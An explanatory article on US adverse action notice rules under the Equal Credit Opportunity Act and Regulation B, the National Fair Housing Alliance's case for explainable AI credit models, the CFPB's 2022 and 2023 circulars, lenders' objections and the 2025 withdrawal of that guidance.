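# The National Fair Housing Alliance on adverse action notices and explainable AI credit decisions

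## What lenders must tell applicants they refuse

In the United States, a lender that turns down a credit application must give the applicant its specific main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress extended it to race, color, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules under the Act, called Regulation B, and publishes an Official Commentary on how to read them. The CFPB took over the regulation from the Federal Reserve Board in 2011 and made only technical changes at the time, according to its April 2026 amending rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). Much of the wording therefore predates the AI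 models to which lenders must now apply it.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) is one of the parties in a dispute over how the duty to give reasons applies to AI credit decisions. NFHA is a civil rights organization, founded in 1988, that works against discrimination in housing and lending. Its president, Lisa Rice (2024), described it to a Senate subcommittee as the trade association for more than 170 fair housing and justice-centered groups. Researchers and engineers at its Responsible AI Lab have studied mortgage underwriting models, and NFHA's *Responsible AI Lab* page lists explainability among the Lab's five lines of work. NFHA holds that the duty to give reasons applies in full when an AI model makes the decision, and that a lender should not use a model it cannot explain.

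Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* describes the notice as a way of bringing transparency to underwriting, the process by which a lender decides whom to lend to. A lender that has to write down why it refused someone will find it harder to refuse for a forbidden reason. An applicant who learns that a debt collection counted against her can check whether the record is right and, if it is, work on it. The reasons must be true to expose discrimination and must also be usable to help the applicant, but Regulation B is much stricter about accuracy than about usability.

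### When the duty arises

Section 1691(d) of title 15 of the U.S. Code, published on the federal government's govinfo site, requires a creditor to notify an applicant of its decision within thirty days of receiving a completed application. It also entitles every applicant who suffers "adverse action" to a statement of reasons. Regulation B adds more detailed requirements.

Adverse action covers more than a flat refusal. Under the definitions in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, it takes three forms:

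- The lender refuses credit in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms requested, unless it makes a counteroffer that the applicant accepts.
- The lender closes an account or worsens its terms, without doing the same to all or substantially all accounts of that class.
- The lender refuses an application for a higher credit limit.

The definition of adverse action leaves out changes the customer agreed to, steps a lender takes because an account is inactive or in default, most refusals at a shop's till, and refusals because the law forbids the loan or the lender does not offer that kind of credit. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.2* does include, for example, a lender closing accounts with limits under $400 while keeping larger ones open. An informal inquiry can also become an application, and the lender then owes a notice, if it evaluates information about a person and tells that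 person it would decline.

Section 1002.9, reproduced in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, sets the deadlines for the notice and what it must contain. A lender must send it within 30 days of receiving a completed application, 30 days of acting against an existing account, or 90 days of making a counteroffer that the applicant does not accept. The notice must be in writing and must state what the lender did, give the lender's name and address, set out ECOA's ban on discrimination, and name the federal agency that supervises the lender.

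The lender can then either state its specific reasons in the notice or disclose that the applicant has a right to them. An applicant who is told only of this right has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender has another 30 to answer, so someone who applied on January 1 might not learn why they were refused until about the end of April. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may do all of this orally, and a business applicant with revenue above $1 million gets written reasons only if it requests them in writing.

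Whichever route the lender takes, the statement of reasons must be specific and must indicate the principal reasons, meaning the factors that contributed most to the decision. Under Section 1002.9, a lender may not say merely that it acted on its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Everyone whom a scoring system rejects has fallen short of the qualifying score, so that statement does not tell any of them what counted against them.

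### Which reasons will do

Arguments about AI rely mostly on the Official Commentary to paragraph 9(b)(2), in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. Its central requirement is that the reasons a creditor gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If the lender uses a credit scoring system, the reasons may relate only to factors that the system scored, and they must include every factor that was a principal reason for the refusal, even if the applicant will find it baffling. The Commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example. A lender whose system marks applicants down for an old car must tell them so, and cannot substitute a reason that sounds more relevant to creditworthiness.

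The Commentary sets no required number of reasons and no legal maximum. The CFPB says only that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant, and four has become a natural stopping point.

A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice may list "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. This omission does little harm with traditional factors, because most people can guess which direction is bad. But a model might penalize both very few and very many open accounts, so an applicant refused for "number of open accounts" could receive an accurate, lawful reason and still not know what to change.

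The Commentary also covers lenders that decide in stages, as many do. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. Some systems reject anyone with a particular factor, such as a bankruptcy on file, and the lender must then disclose that factor. A lender that had enough data to make a decision, and made one, cannot give "incomplete application" as a reason.

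### Two ways of picking the reasons from a score

A scoring system may use dozens of factors, so a lender needs a procedure for finding the principal ones. The CFPB does not prescribe one, but it describes two that it will accept. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may use any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either one.

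In an invented example, a lender's scorecard has a pass mark of 200. The applicant in the table scores 160, so the lender refuses the loan.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank references | 30 | 50 | 20 | 54 | 24 |
| Credit experience | 40 | 55 | 15 | 75 | 35 |
| Length of residence | 35 | 40 | 5 | 45 | 10 |
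| Recent credit inquiries | 55 | 57 | 2 | 60 | 5 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | 42 | 234 | 74 |

The applicant's worst factor is bank references when compared with people who barely passed, but credit experience when compared with everyone. Both answers are valid because the first comparison shows what separated this person from a bare pass, while the second shows what separated them from the typical applicant. In this example, a notice with two reasons would list the same two factors under either method. On a scorecard with thirty factors and room for four reasons, the two methods could produce different lists, and both would be acceptable under the Commentary.

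### The forms lenders use

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains Regulation B's sample letters, and a lender that properly uses the relevant ones satisfies the duty to state its reasons. Form C-1 is a checklist of 23 reasons, including "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", "length of employment", "no credit file" and "garnishment or attachment", followed by a line marked "other". Form C-5 is for lenders that prefer to give reasons on request.

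Form C-3 is for credit scoring, and its drafters had a points-based scorecard in mind. The letter tells the applicant that the lender's system "assigns a numerical value to the various items of information" in an application, that the applicant did not earn enough points, and that certain items are the reasons the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants". The sample items are insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience and the number of recent inquiries on the credit report.

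The checklist is a convenience, but ticking the nearest reason does not satisfy the rule if the true factor is not listed. In the appendix's example, a lender that considers references from banks but not from finance companies must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". A lender that applied the same precision to a model that draws on, say, the pattern of deposits in a checking account would have to give reasons well beyond the 23 printed on the checklist.

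Applicants often receive a second set of disclosures in the same letter. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that relied on a credit report to name the reporting agency and disclose any credit score it used, along with the key factors that lowered the score. These factors explain the score rather than the lender's decision, and the CFPB states explicitly that disclosing them does not satisfy the lender's duty under ECOA.

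### What the 2026 amendment left alone

None of these requirements changed when the CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026. The amendment took effect on July 21, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The CFPB revised sections 1002.4, 1002.6, 1002.8 and 1002.15 and some of the regulation's comments, chiefly to remove liability for disparate impact, which is discrimination shown by a neutral practice's unequal effect. It did not change section 1002.9, the Commentary to that section or the sample forms. Under one of the revised comments, a lender that rejects someone for not meeting the terms of a special purpose credit program, a scheme for people who would otherwise go without credit, must still send the notice.

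Public Citizen's *Groups Sue CFPB to Block Dismantling of Fair and Affordable Credit Protections* reports that NFHA and three co-plaintiffs have sued over the amendment. A second suit followed on October 29. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) lists three changes that the suit targets, and none of them is to the adverse action notice. Lenders will owe applicants the same reasons as before, whoever wins.

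### Scorecards and machine-learning models

A scorecard suits these rules because it is a sum. The points for each factor depend on that factor and nothing else, so the total is

score = points for factor 1 + points for factor 2 + … + points for factor *n*.

The gap between an applicant and any benchmark therefore splits exactly into gaps on the separate factors. In the table, the applicant falls 42 points short of the near-pass average, which is the sum of gaps of 20, 15, 5 and 2 points. Two clerks working by hand would get the same principal reasons.

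Many machine-learning models have no such columns. A common type combines hundreds of small decision trees, each a short sequence of yes-or-no tests on several variables, and the effect of one variable on the result depends on the values of the others. Suppose such a model deducts nothing for a short stay at the current address or for irregular income alone, but deducts 40 points when an application shows both. An applicant with both misses the pass mark by 30 points, and correcting either one restores all 40. If the lender attributes to each factor the points restored by correcting it, the two attributions total 80 points, although the model deducted only 40. If the lender instead starts with an application that has neither problem and adds them one at a time, the first accounts for no points and the second for all 40, whichever comes second.

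Shapley values, a widely used technique for explaining a model's output after the fact, split the loss evenly in a case like this one. The even split is a convention, and the lender cannot read it off the model as it can read points off a scorecard. The lender could disclose both factors when there are only two, but when the model uses several hundred variables and the letter has room for four reasons, the convention can determine which reasons the applicant is given.

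Overlapping variables add to the problem. If thirty of a model's inputs are different measures of card balances, each may contribute little, and whether card balances make the top four can depend on whether the lender groups the thirty before ranking them. Not every machine-learning model behaves this way, because a developer can forbid interactions between variables. The model is then a sum again, though usually a more complicated one than a scorecard.

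Regulation B makes no allowance for the difference, a point the CFPB addressed in circulars in 2022 and 2023. The CFPB defines a credit scoring system as one that evaluates creditworthiness "mechanically, based on key attributes of the applicant" and aspects of the transaction. That definition fits a machine-learning model as well as it fits a scorecard. To qualify as statistically sound, a system must also be based on data about creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants, serve the lender's legitimate business interests, and be validated at the start and periodically afterward. A model that fails those tests is classed as a "judgmental" system, which is an odd fit because the Commentary on such systems refers to the factors that "the person making the decision" reviewed.

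In either case, the lender must name the factors that actually led to the refusal. It may use another method to identify them, but only if the results are substantially similar to those of one of the two sample methods, both of which compare points factor by factor. If a model assigns no points to separate factors, the lender must first construct those points, and the accuracy of the notice depends on how well it does so.

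## NFHA's case for explainable credit decisions

NFHA set out its position most fully in a letter of July 1, 2021, which it signed with 43 other organizations. The letter went to five federal financial regulators: the CFPB, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the agency that oversees credit unions, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. That March, the regulators had asked the public how financial institutions use AI and whether any rules needed clarifying.

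*Leading Civil Rights, Consumer, and Technology Advocates Urge the Federal Financial Regulators* (2021), the National Fair Housing Alliance's press release announcing the letter, lists everyone who signed. The signatories include the American Civil Liberties Union, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, the National Consumer Law Center, the Center for Responsible Lending and the Center for Democracy & Technology. FairPlay AI, a company that sells tools for checking compliance with fair lending law, also signed.

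Adverse action notices took up a small part of a 45-page letter that was mostly about discrimination, and the ten priorities in NFHA's press release do not mention them. The regulators had asked three questions about explainability and, separately, in question 15, how a lender that uses AI can identify its reasons for refusing credit. The signatories answered question 15 by referring to what they had written on explainability. They argued that in both cases a lender needs to understand its model to tell whether it is obeying the law.

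### Understanding the model and understanding the refusal

The signatories used "explainability" to mean the ability to tell how a model produced an outcome for one individual, and "interpretability" to mean the ability to tell how the model works across a population. A lender might know that its model relies mostly on payment history but not know why it refused a particular applicant who has never missed a payment. It might also be able to explain each refusal plausibly but fail to notice that one variable lowers scores across a whole neighborhood. The signatories wanted lenders to have both kinds of understanding, and regulators to keep lenders from using models without "robust methods" for understanding them.

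To show that the problem was common, the signatories cited a survey, published by the credit-scoring company FICO, in which 65% of companies could not explain specifically how their AI models reached decisions or predictions. The figure is weak support for the argument because a company that cannot explain its model may never have tried, and because the signatories did not say how many of the companies were lenders.

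### What an opaque model can hide

The signatories' main worry was that a lender could discriminate without knowing it. For example, a model might lower the score of anyone who shops at a certain chain of stores. If that variable predicts default only because most of the chain's customers belong to a group that lenders have long steered into bad loans, the model is in effect scoring people by race. The signatories argued that using such a stand-in would be illegal and could amount to disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. A lender that cannot see how its model uses the variable may not be able to detect the problem.

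An opaque model also weakens the lender's legal defense. Under disparate impact law, a practice that falls more heavily on a protected group must serve a legitimate business need, so the lender has to show that a variable helps predict repayment in its own right. The signatories doubted that a lender could show this for a model it cannot interpret.

Even a model that passes both tests may have a less discriminatory alternative. The signatories accepted that a lender can usually measure whether a model has an unequal effect, which takes only the model's decisions and the applicants' race or sex, recorded or estimated. But they thought a fairer version was harder to find if nobody knows which variables cause the gap. This is their weakest point about discrimination, because a lender can train many versions of a model and compare their accuracy and their effects on each group without understanding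 any of them. Understanding them would, however, make the search quicker and its results easier to defend.

The law behind these points has changed since 2021. ECOA still forbids disparate treatment, so the concern about stand-ins for race is as strong as it was. The business-need test and the search for alternatives come from disparate impact law, which the CFPB removed from Regulation B in 2026. NFHA is challenging that amendment in court. The Fair Housing Act also protects mortgage applicants, but the Department of Housing and Urban Development has proposed removing disparate impact from its regulations under that Act too, as the National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) noted in a letter of August 14, 2026, to Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee. For car loans, credit cards and other non-mortgage credit, NFHA's argument now depends more on the duty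 to give reasons than it did when the coalition first wrote.

### Reasons an applicant can use

The signatories read ECOA as meant to let applicants understand a refusal, judge whether the stated reason was the real one, and check that the lender had not discriminated. They wrote that a notice drawn from a model nobody can explain "will not be helpful or actionable". They wanted the CFPB to say that lenders using AI must be able to give "consistent, specific reasons that consumers can understand and respond to, as appropriate".

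The last two words are a sensible concession, because some true reasons, such as a short credit history, leave the applicant with little to do but wait. In a footnote, the signatories asked regulators to consider how the variables and explanations that lenders use could give people recourse, meaning the ability to change the outcome by acting on the reasons. They acknowledged that the regulators' questions did not focus on this. They considered accuracy and specificity existing legal duties and hoped regulators would add recourse.

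### Why complexity is no excuse

NFHA concludes that a lender should not use a model it cannot explain. Regulation B requires reasons that accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and it makes no exception for complicated models. A lender that cannot work out which factors led to a refusal cannot know whether its notice is accurate, so it risks breaking the law each time it refuses someone. The only sure way to avoid that risk is to use a different model. The signatories argue more generally that lenders should not use AI models whose fair lending risks they "cannot reasonably assess", both for the population and for individual consumers. In support, they cite a 2019 OCC publication stating that bank management "should be able to explain and defend underwriting and modeling decisions".

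This reading of the regulation is hard to fault, but the word "reasonably" is unclear. The signatories did not ask regulators to ban machine learning or send lenders back to scorecards, and they noted that AI models vary widely in how explainable they are. They also did not say how closely an explanation must match what the model did before a lender may rely on it. A lender using a black-box model and a post-hoc method such as Shapley values could claim to meet their standard, and a skeptic could dispute that claim. The rule might exclude many models or very few, depending on how well such methods work.

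### The complaints about the CFPB

In July 2020, three CFPB officials published a blog post about adverse action notices and AI in which they stressed the "flexibility" of Regulation B. They reminded lenders that a notice need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A lender could even disclose a factor whose connection to creditworthiness "may be unclear to the applicant". The officials also described CFPB programs that companies could use as safe harbors while they tested new approaches.

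The signatories thought the post showed too little commitment to the letter and spirit of ECOA. They objected to its emphasis but did not accuse the CFPB of misreading its own rule, which would have been hard to argue because the post's statements are in the Official Commentary. More helpful notices would require changing the Commentary itself, and they asked for that change.

They particularly doubted the Commentary's two sample methods for choosing principal reasons, both of which select the factors on which an applicant fell furthest below an average. They pointed out that a large shortfall may be a poor guide to whether improving that factor would lead to approval, or whether the applicant could realistically improve it. They objected most strongly on this point to the method that uses the average of all applicants.

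In an invented case that illustrates their point, a lender's pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 190. She is 40 points below the average applicant on length of credit history and 15 points below on card balances, so the method ranks credit history first. But one more year of history would earn her only 2 points, while paying her card balances down to the average would earn her 15, enough to get the loan. Both reasons would probably appear on her notice, but it wouldn't show which one to work on.

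The signatories also doubted that an average score for each factor means much in an AI model, which may not assign points to separate factors. This objection concerns accuracy, which Regulation B already requires, so the CFPB has a reason to revisit the sample methods under current law. In the card balances example, however, "length of credit history" is a true and lawful reason, so making lenders put the more useful reason first would require a new rule.

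The coalition's requests on explanation were fairly concrete:

- The CFPB should state immediately that the complications of AI do not relieve lenders of the duty to give accurate reasons.
- The CFPB should amend Regulation B and the Commentary to make clear that methods which "do not reliably return sensible and accurate results" break the rule.
- Lenders should document how they generate their notices and show that the mechanism reliably produces consistent, specific reasons.
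- Regulators should hire people who can test explanation methods, publish what they expect of lenders, and act against those whose compliance systems fall short.

The request for documentation may be the most useful of these, because nobody can tell whether a notice is accurate just by reading it. An examiner has to see how the lender derived the stated reasons from the model.

### From accurate reasons to useful ones

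Five months later, in December 2021, NFHA's leaders made a stronger case for usefulness in a paper published by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Rice wrote it with Michael Akinwumi, who leads NFHA's work on AI, and three others, including Kareem Saleh and John Merrill, who were the chief executive and chief technology officer of FairPlay. The company provided paid advisory services to NFHA, according to a disclosure in the paper. FairPlay had an evident commercial interest in the paper's call for more rigorous fair lending testing, but a less obvious one in its proposals on notices.

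Akinwumi, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *An AI fair lending policy agenda for the federal financial regulators*, repeated the coalition's view that AI does not excuse lenders from giving accurate reasons. They also wrote that lenders treat adverse action notices as formalities and rarely design them to help anyone. They cited no study for this, but their examples from Regulation B's sample forms are persuasive. "Limited credit experience" may be true and still leave the applicant with no idea what to do. They suggested that a better notice would also mention a secured loan, some other credit-building product or a co-signer. "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report" leaves unclear whether the number was too high or too low.

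Akinwumi and colleagues proposed that the CFPB require lenders to state the direction in which each principal reason counted. They also proposed that it "explore requiring" counterfactuals, which they defined as the changes that would most improve the applicant's chances of getting credit in future. Stating a direction would be a small addition to a notice, at least for a factor that always counts the same way. A counterfactual is a different kind of statement from a reason. If a lender refuses someone mainly because of a bankruptcy, the most effective thing the applicant can do now might be to pay down a credit card. That advice would be useful, but a lender that gave it in place of the bankruptcy would break the existing rule. The proposal was to add counterfactuals to the principal reasons, which would need a change in the regulation.

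In February 2022 NFHA published Purpose, Process, and Monitoring, a framework for auditing algorithms in housing and lending. Much of it concerns discrimination, but it also has auditors review a model's known limitations and assumptions, and when a lender may use the model outside its intended purpose. In 2026 NFHA cited the framework for the principle that a trustworthy model's outcomes should be explainable and that "the structure of the model should enable that explainability". That goes beyond the 2021 letter, which called only for lenders to have robust methods for understanding their models. Read strictly, the principle favors models that people can follow directly over black-box models that are explained afterward.

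In a written statement to a Senate forum on AI in October 2023, and before a Senate subcommittee in January 2024, Rice said that NFHA advocates a consumer's right to explanations for automated decisions. The most specific requests came in July 2024, when Rice (2024), in *AI Innovation Explored*, testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, asked for legislation requiring AI systems that make decisions about people to be explainable both in technical terms and in language the public can follow. Rice also said that notices about automated decisions should give people "a path to improve their outcomes". Rice reminded lenders that using another company's model does not protect them from liability, so they could not blame the vendor for a refusal they were unable to explain.

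By then the CFPB had stated, in circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, that lenders using complex algorithms also have a duty to give reasons. This was close to the immediate statement the coalition had asked for in 2021, though that does not show that the letter prompted it. Rice told the House committee what the CFPB had "clarified" in 2023 without praising or criticizing it. In a later passage, on testing models for discrimination, she complained that the regulators had "yet to issue guidance" after the many responses they received in 2021, so the circulars on notices evidently did not meet that larger request.

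### The letters of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked which federal rules were holding back AI. It named explainability, along with liability and human oversight, as a possible "regulatory mismatch". The National Fair Housing Alliance (2025) replied on October 26 in a joint letter with the Leadership Conference, the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Consumer Law Center and other groups. They argued that explainability is a safeguard and doesn't obstruct innovation, and compared a lender's duty to explain its decisions with food labels and product liability. They slightly overstated that duty by saying lenders must explain how they made a decision, when Regulation B requires only the principal reasons for it.

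The coalition added that many leaders in AI shared its view, citing a Microsoft blog post and an interview with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Neither company is a lender, and the Altman quotation is about government oversight of the most powerful AI models, which has little to do with explaining why a lender refused a loan.

In its 2025 letter, NFHA asked for enforceable explainability standards for all AI systems with serious consequences for people. It recommended feature importance analysis, which ranks a model's inputs by their influence on the result, and counterfactual reasoning. Lenders can apply both after the fact to a model they don't understand. A lender that used them carefully might satisfy the letter but not meet NFHA's 2022 principle that the model's own structure should make its outcomes explainable. NFHA repeated that principle in 2026, so its documents leave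 some doubt about whether a good post-hoc explanation would be enough.

The 2025 letter also contains a mistake about the CFPB. The signatories urged the White House to protect the agency's guidance "applying disparate impact standards to algorithmic credit models", citing the CFPB's 2023 announcement on credit denials by lenders using AI. That announcement concerns the reasons lenders must give when they refuse credit, so it is poor evidence that the CFPB had told lenders how to test AI models for disparate impact. The citation is also weak evidence of what NFHA thought of the circular itself.

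NFHA gave its clearest support for the CFPB's guidance on notices after the agency had withdrawn it. In its August 2026 letter to Waters, sent in its own name, NFHA called it unfortunate that the CFPB had withdrawn guidance "seeking to provide greater clarity to creditors", and cited the 2022 circular. The letter restated almost word for word the 2021 position that AI does not relieve lenders of the duty to give reasons, and that lenders using it must be able to produce consistent, specific reasons that consumers can understand. NFHA had always based this duty on ECOA and Regulation B, so the withdrawal gave it no reason to change its argument.

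One of the two proposals the letter added was for Congress to create comparable duties for AI systems in housing and finance that ECOA does not cover. The obvious candidate is the software landlords use to screen tenants, and Rice had told the House committee about a court case over a tenant's score that nobody could explain. The Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires a notice when a landlord rejects someone because of a consumer report, but NFHA also wanted specific reasons that are "both actionable and accurate". Regulation B does not require a lender's reasons to be actionable, so on this point a landlord's software would face a stricter standard than a bank's.

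The other proposal was a list of the variables that an AI system uses to approve or reject people. The system's owner would either publish the list or keep it for regulators to inspect. NFHA argued that this requirement would make developers think about fairness before release, help regulators decide which systems to examine, and let the public debate whether a given variable belongs in such a decision.

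The 2021 letter describes a dispute that suggests how that might work. Two advocacy groups objected to how Upstart, an online lending platform, used data about applicants' education. Upstart later stopped grouping colleges by their average SAT and ACT scores in its models. The groups could object without understanding the rest of the model because they knew the company was using education data. A list of the model's inputs would be much less help to a rejected applicant, since it wouldn't show which of them had counted against that person.

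## The CFPB circulars, the lenders' objections and the withdrawal

Lenders' duty to give reasons stayed the same between 2020 and 2025, but the CFPB first encouraged them to experiment with AI, then warned them about it, and finally withdrew the warnings.

### An invitation to experiment

On July 7, 2020, the CFPB published the blog post that NFHA's coalition later criticized, according to Orrick's *CFPB seeking innovation in adverse action notices when using artificial intelligence* (2020). In the post, *Innovation spotlight*, CFPB officials argued that AI could help lenders assess people whom ordinary credit scoring leaves out. The agency had estimated in 2015 that 26 million American adults had no record at the nationwide credit bureaus and that another 19 million had too little in their files for a widely used model to score. The officials thought uncertainty about the rules might be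 slowing lenders' adoption of AI.

The officials stressed that neither ECOA nor Regulation B prescribes a list of reasons, so a lender that uses unusual data can write reasons that reflect it. They thought the freedom to name a factor without explaining how it affected the decision would help with AI models whose "variables and key reasons are known" but whose logic is not intuitive. They did not suggest that a lender could use this flexibility without knowing which factors led to a refusal.

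They named three problems they wanted to explore with the industry:

- The Commentary's two sample methods for choosing principal reasons date from 1982, and lenders might not know how to apply them to current models.
- Explanation methods might not be accurate for deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, or for other complex models that combine many smaller ones.
- Lenders needed a way to describe unfamiliar data, and interactions between factors, that was both accurate and understandable to applicants.

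A lender could test a new kind of notice under the CFPB's trial disclosure program, which offered a legal safe harbor. The officials suggested interactive notices and more information about how underwriting works, and said the results might support amending Regulation B or its Commentary. The two methods from 1982 are still in the Commentary.

### The 2022 circular

On May 26, 2022, under a new director, Rohit Chopra, the CFPB took a firmer position. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), known as Circular 2022-03, it said that lenders must give applicants a statement of specific reasons for refusing credit, even when their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons. It added that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means it cannot give specific and accurate reasons.

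The legal argument is essentially the one NFHA's coalition had made a year earlier. The duty to give accurate reasons has no exception for complicated technology, so a lender cannot defend itself by saying it does not understand its own model.

To support this reading, the CFPB pointed to the notice's two purposes. It cited two federal appeals court decisions, from 1983 and 2004, to show that the notice is meant to prevent discrimination, and a 1976 Senate report to show that it is meant to help applicants.

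Like the coalition, the CFPB stopped short of banning black-box models. Only one endnote addresses the hard question of whether a lender can extract accurate reasons from such a model. In it, the CFPB noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must be able to validate those approximations, and that validation "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

The endnote does not specify an acceptable test or how much error the CFPB would tolerate, and neither does the coalition's letter.

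### Why the checklist is no safe harbor

The CFPB issued the second circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), on September 19, 2023, as Circular 2023-03. It repeated Regulation B's warning that a lender whose real reason for refusing someone is missing from the regulation's sample checklist does not satisfy the law by ticking the closest reason. The lender must change the form, or tick "other" and write the reason in.

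The CFPB also warned that a reason can be too broad even if it is not exactly false. Its first example was a model that rejects an applicant because of her profession. The lender may believe that her profession indicates her future earnings, and so choose "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" from the checklist. The CFPB considered this a likely violation of the rule.

The difference matters to the applicant. If a freelance musician is told that her income is too low, she will try to earn more or borrow less, although the same lender might have approved a dentist's receptionist with the same income. If the notice names her occupation, she knows why she was denied, and a lawyer can ask whether the model is using occupation as a proxy for sex or race. Regulation B's sample letter for credit scoring already lists "type of occupation" as a reason, so the CFPB was not asking for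 anything unusual.

Its second example was a lender that cuts an existing customer's credit limit, or closes her account, because of where she shops or what she buys. The CFPB thought that giving "purchasing history" or "disfavored business patronage" as the reason would likely be too vague, and that the lender would probably have to disclose details such as the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods. It cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a lender, CompuCredit, had limited customers' credit lines partly because they used businesses such as pawn shops and nightclubs. The CFPB added that a lender could fully disclose such a factor and still break the law by using it, if the factor discriminates.

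Neither circular had the force of a regulation, though lenders were still bound by ECOA and Regulation B. The CFPB addressed the circulars to the agencies that enforce consumer financial law, including state attorneys general and the bank regulators, and said they imposed no legal requirements on anyone outside the CFPB.

### What lenders and their lawyers objected to

The Mortgage Bankers Association (2021), which represents the real estate finance industry, raised its concerns before either circular appeared. It wrote to the five federal regulators on July 1, 2021, the same day as NFHA's coalition and in answer to the same questions. It argued that uncertainty about old rules was slowing the adoption of models that could widen access to credit. AI lets lenders weigh far more information, including rent and phone payments, and the people whom conventional scoring misses are disproportionately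 Black and Hispanic. The association cited CFPB figures showing that 15% of Black and Hispanic people had no credit record, compared with 9% of white and Asian people.

It also cited the results of the CFPB's first no-action letter, a kind of assurance that the agency does not plan to take enforcement action, which went to Upstart. The company's model approved 27% more applicants than conventional scoring would have, at annual percentage rates that were 16% lower on average. Upstart supplied the information behind those figures. Even if they are accurate, they support using better data and better models, but do not show that lenders need models they cannot explain to get the same gains. The duty to give reasons would prevent those gains only if lenders did need such models.

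The Mortgage Bankers Association described two difficulties with notices. The first was that an AI model may rely on factors that look meaningless to the applicant, which makes it hard to give reasons that would help someone improve their credit. Regulation B does not require helpful reasons, so under current law this is less of a problem than the association feared, though it would become one if NFHA won the changes it wants on recourse. The second was that a model that keeps learning may change the weight it gives each factor, so the main reason for a refusal one day matters less later. But a notice explains a decision the lender has already made, and a lender that keeps the applicant's data and a record of the model version it used can still work out the reasons for that decision.

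The association appreciated the CFPB's earlier remarks about flexibility but wanted something more concrete. It asked for new sample notices covering the factors that commonly lead AI models to refuse applicants.

Lenders' lawyers made a sharper version of this complaint after the first circular. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a blog published by the law firm Troutman Pepper, called the CFPB's statements "hardly novel", since Regulation B had never exempted machine learning. But the firm could not understand why the CFPB had said nothing about the right way to derive reasons from a machine-learning model. The agency had acknowledged the uncertainty in its 2020 post and, a few months later, had hosted a "tech sprint" where participants presented methods for deriving such reasons. By May 2022 it had not endorsed or rejected any of them.

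This is a fair criticism, but a circular would have been the wrong place to address it. Lenders are entitled to rely on the two sample methods in the Commentary, whereas a circular creates no rights. To give lenders the same protection for another method, the CFPB would have had to amend the Commentary. It would also have needed some confidence in the method, because approving an unreliable one would have protected lenders that gave applicants false reasons.

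Other objections concerned the agency's attitude. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022) contrasted the first circular's "ominous tone" with the more accommodating spirit of the blog post. The law firm noted that the CFPB had since added a disclaimer to the post, calling its account of the notice requirements incomplete. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor detected "overt suspicion" of AI and machine learning in the second circular. The CFPB did write there of data "harvested from consumer surveillance", which is not a neutral description of card purchase records, but the agency's tone does not change a lender's duty.

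Troutman Pepper's more substantial point was that the second circular had little to do with AI, because it would apply to any lender using data that the sample forms do not cover. It also seemed to require more detail about that data than about traditional credit records. For example, a lender can tick "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" without naming the debt, but one that relies on shopping records may have to name the type of shop.

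The CFPB answered this in the circular. Applicants expect a missed payment to count against them but may not know that their shopping does, so they need more detail to understand the second reason. Regulation B's example about bank references also shows that the demand for precision applies to older kinds of data too. Still, the two reasons are treated differently. The firm suspected that the CFPB wanted more specific reasons from all lenders, whether or not they used AI. If so, NFHA's leaders would have been pleased, because they had complained in their Brookings paper that the same forms were vague.

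### What both sides wanted

NFHA and the lenders both accepted that the duty to give reasons covers AI, and both asked the CFPB to clarify how lenders should meet it. NFHA's coalition doubted that the 1982 sample methods suit AI models, and Troutman Pepper thought they left lenders without an answer for machine learning. A rule on how lenders can show that their reasons are accurate would have helped both sides, because lenders would have known when they were complying with the law and NFHA would have had a standard for calling a bad notice unlawful.

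The Mortgage Bankers Association hoped that clarity would encourage more lenders to adopt AI, while NFHA wanted it to rule out methods that do not reliably produce accurate results. A strict test would have pleased NFHA but kept some models off the market, and a loose one would have allowed those models over NFHA's objections. The CFPB did not write a test, so it never had to choose between the two. Its circulars confirmed the part of the law on which both sides already agreed.

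### What the CFPB withdrew in 2025

On May 12, 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists them individually, and the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page gives that date for each. The agency offered three reasons:

- It would issue guidance only where guidance was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and it wanted to review existing documents without leaving them in force.
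- It was cutting back its own enforcement, which overlapped with that of other federal and state agencies, so it had no pressing need for interpretive guidance.
- Nobody had a strong claim to rely on the documents, since guidance is generally not binding.

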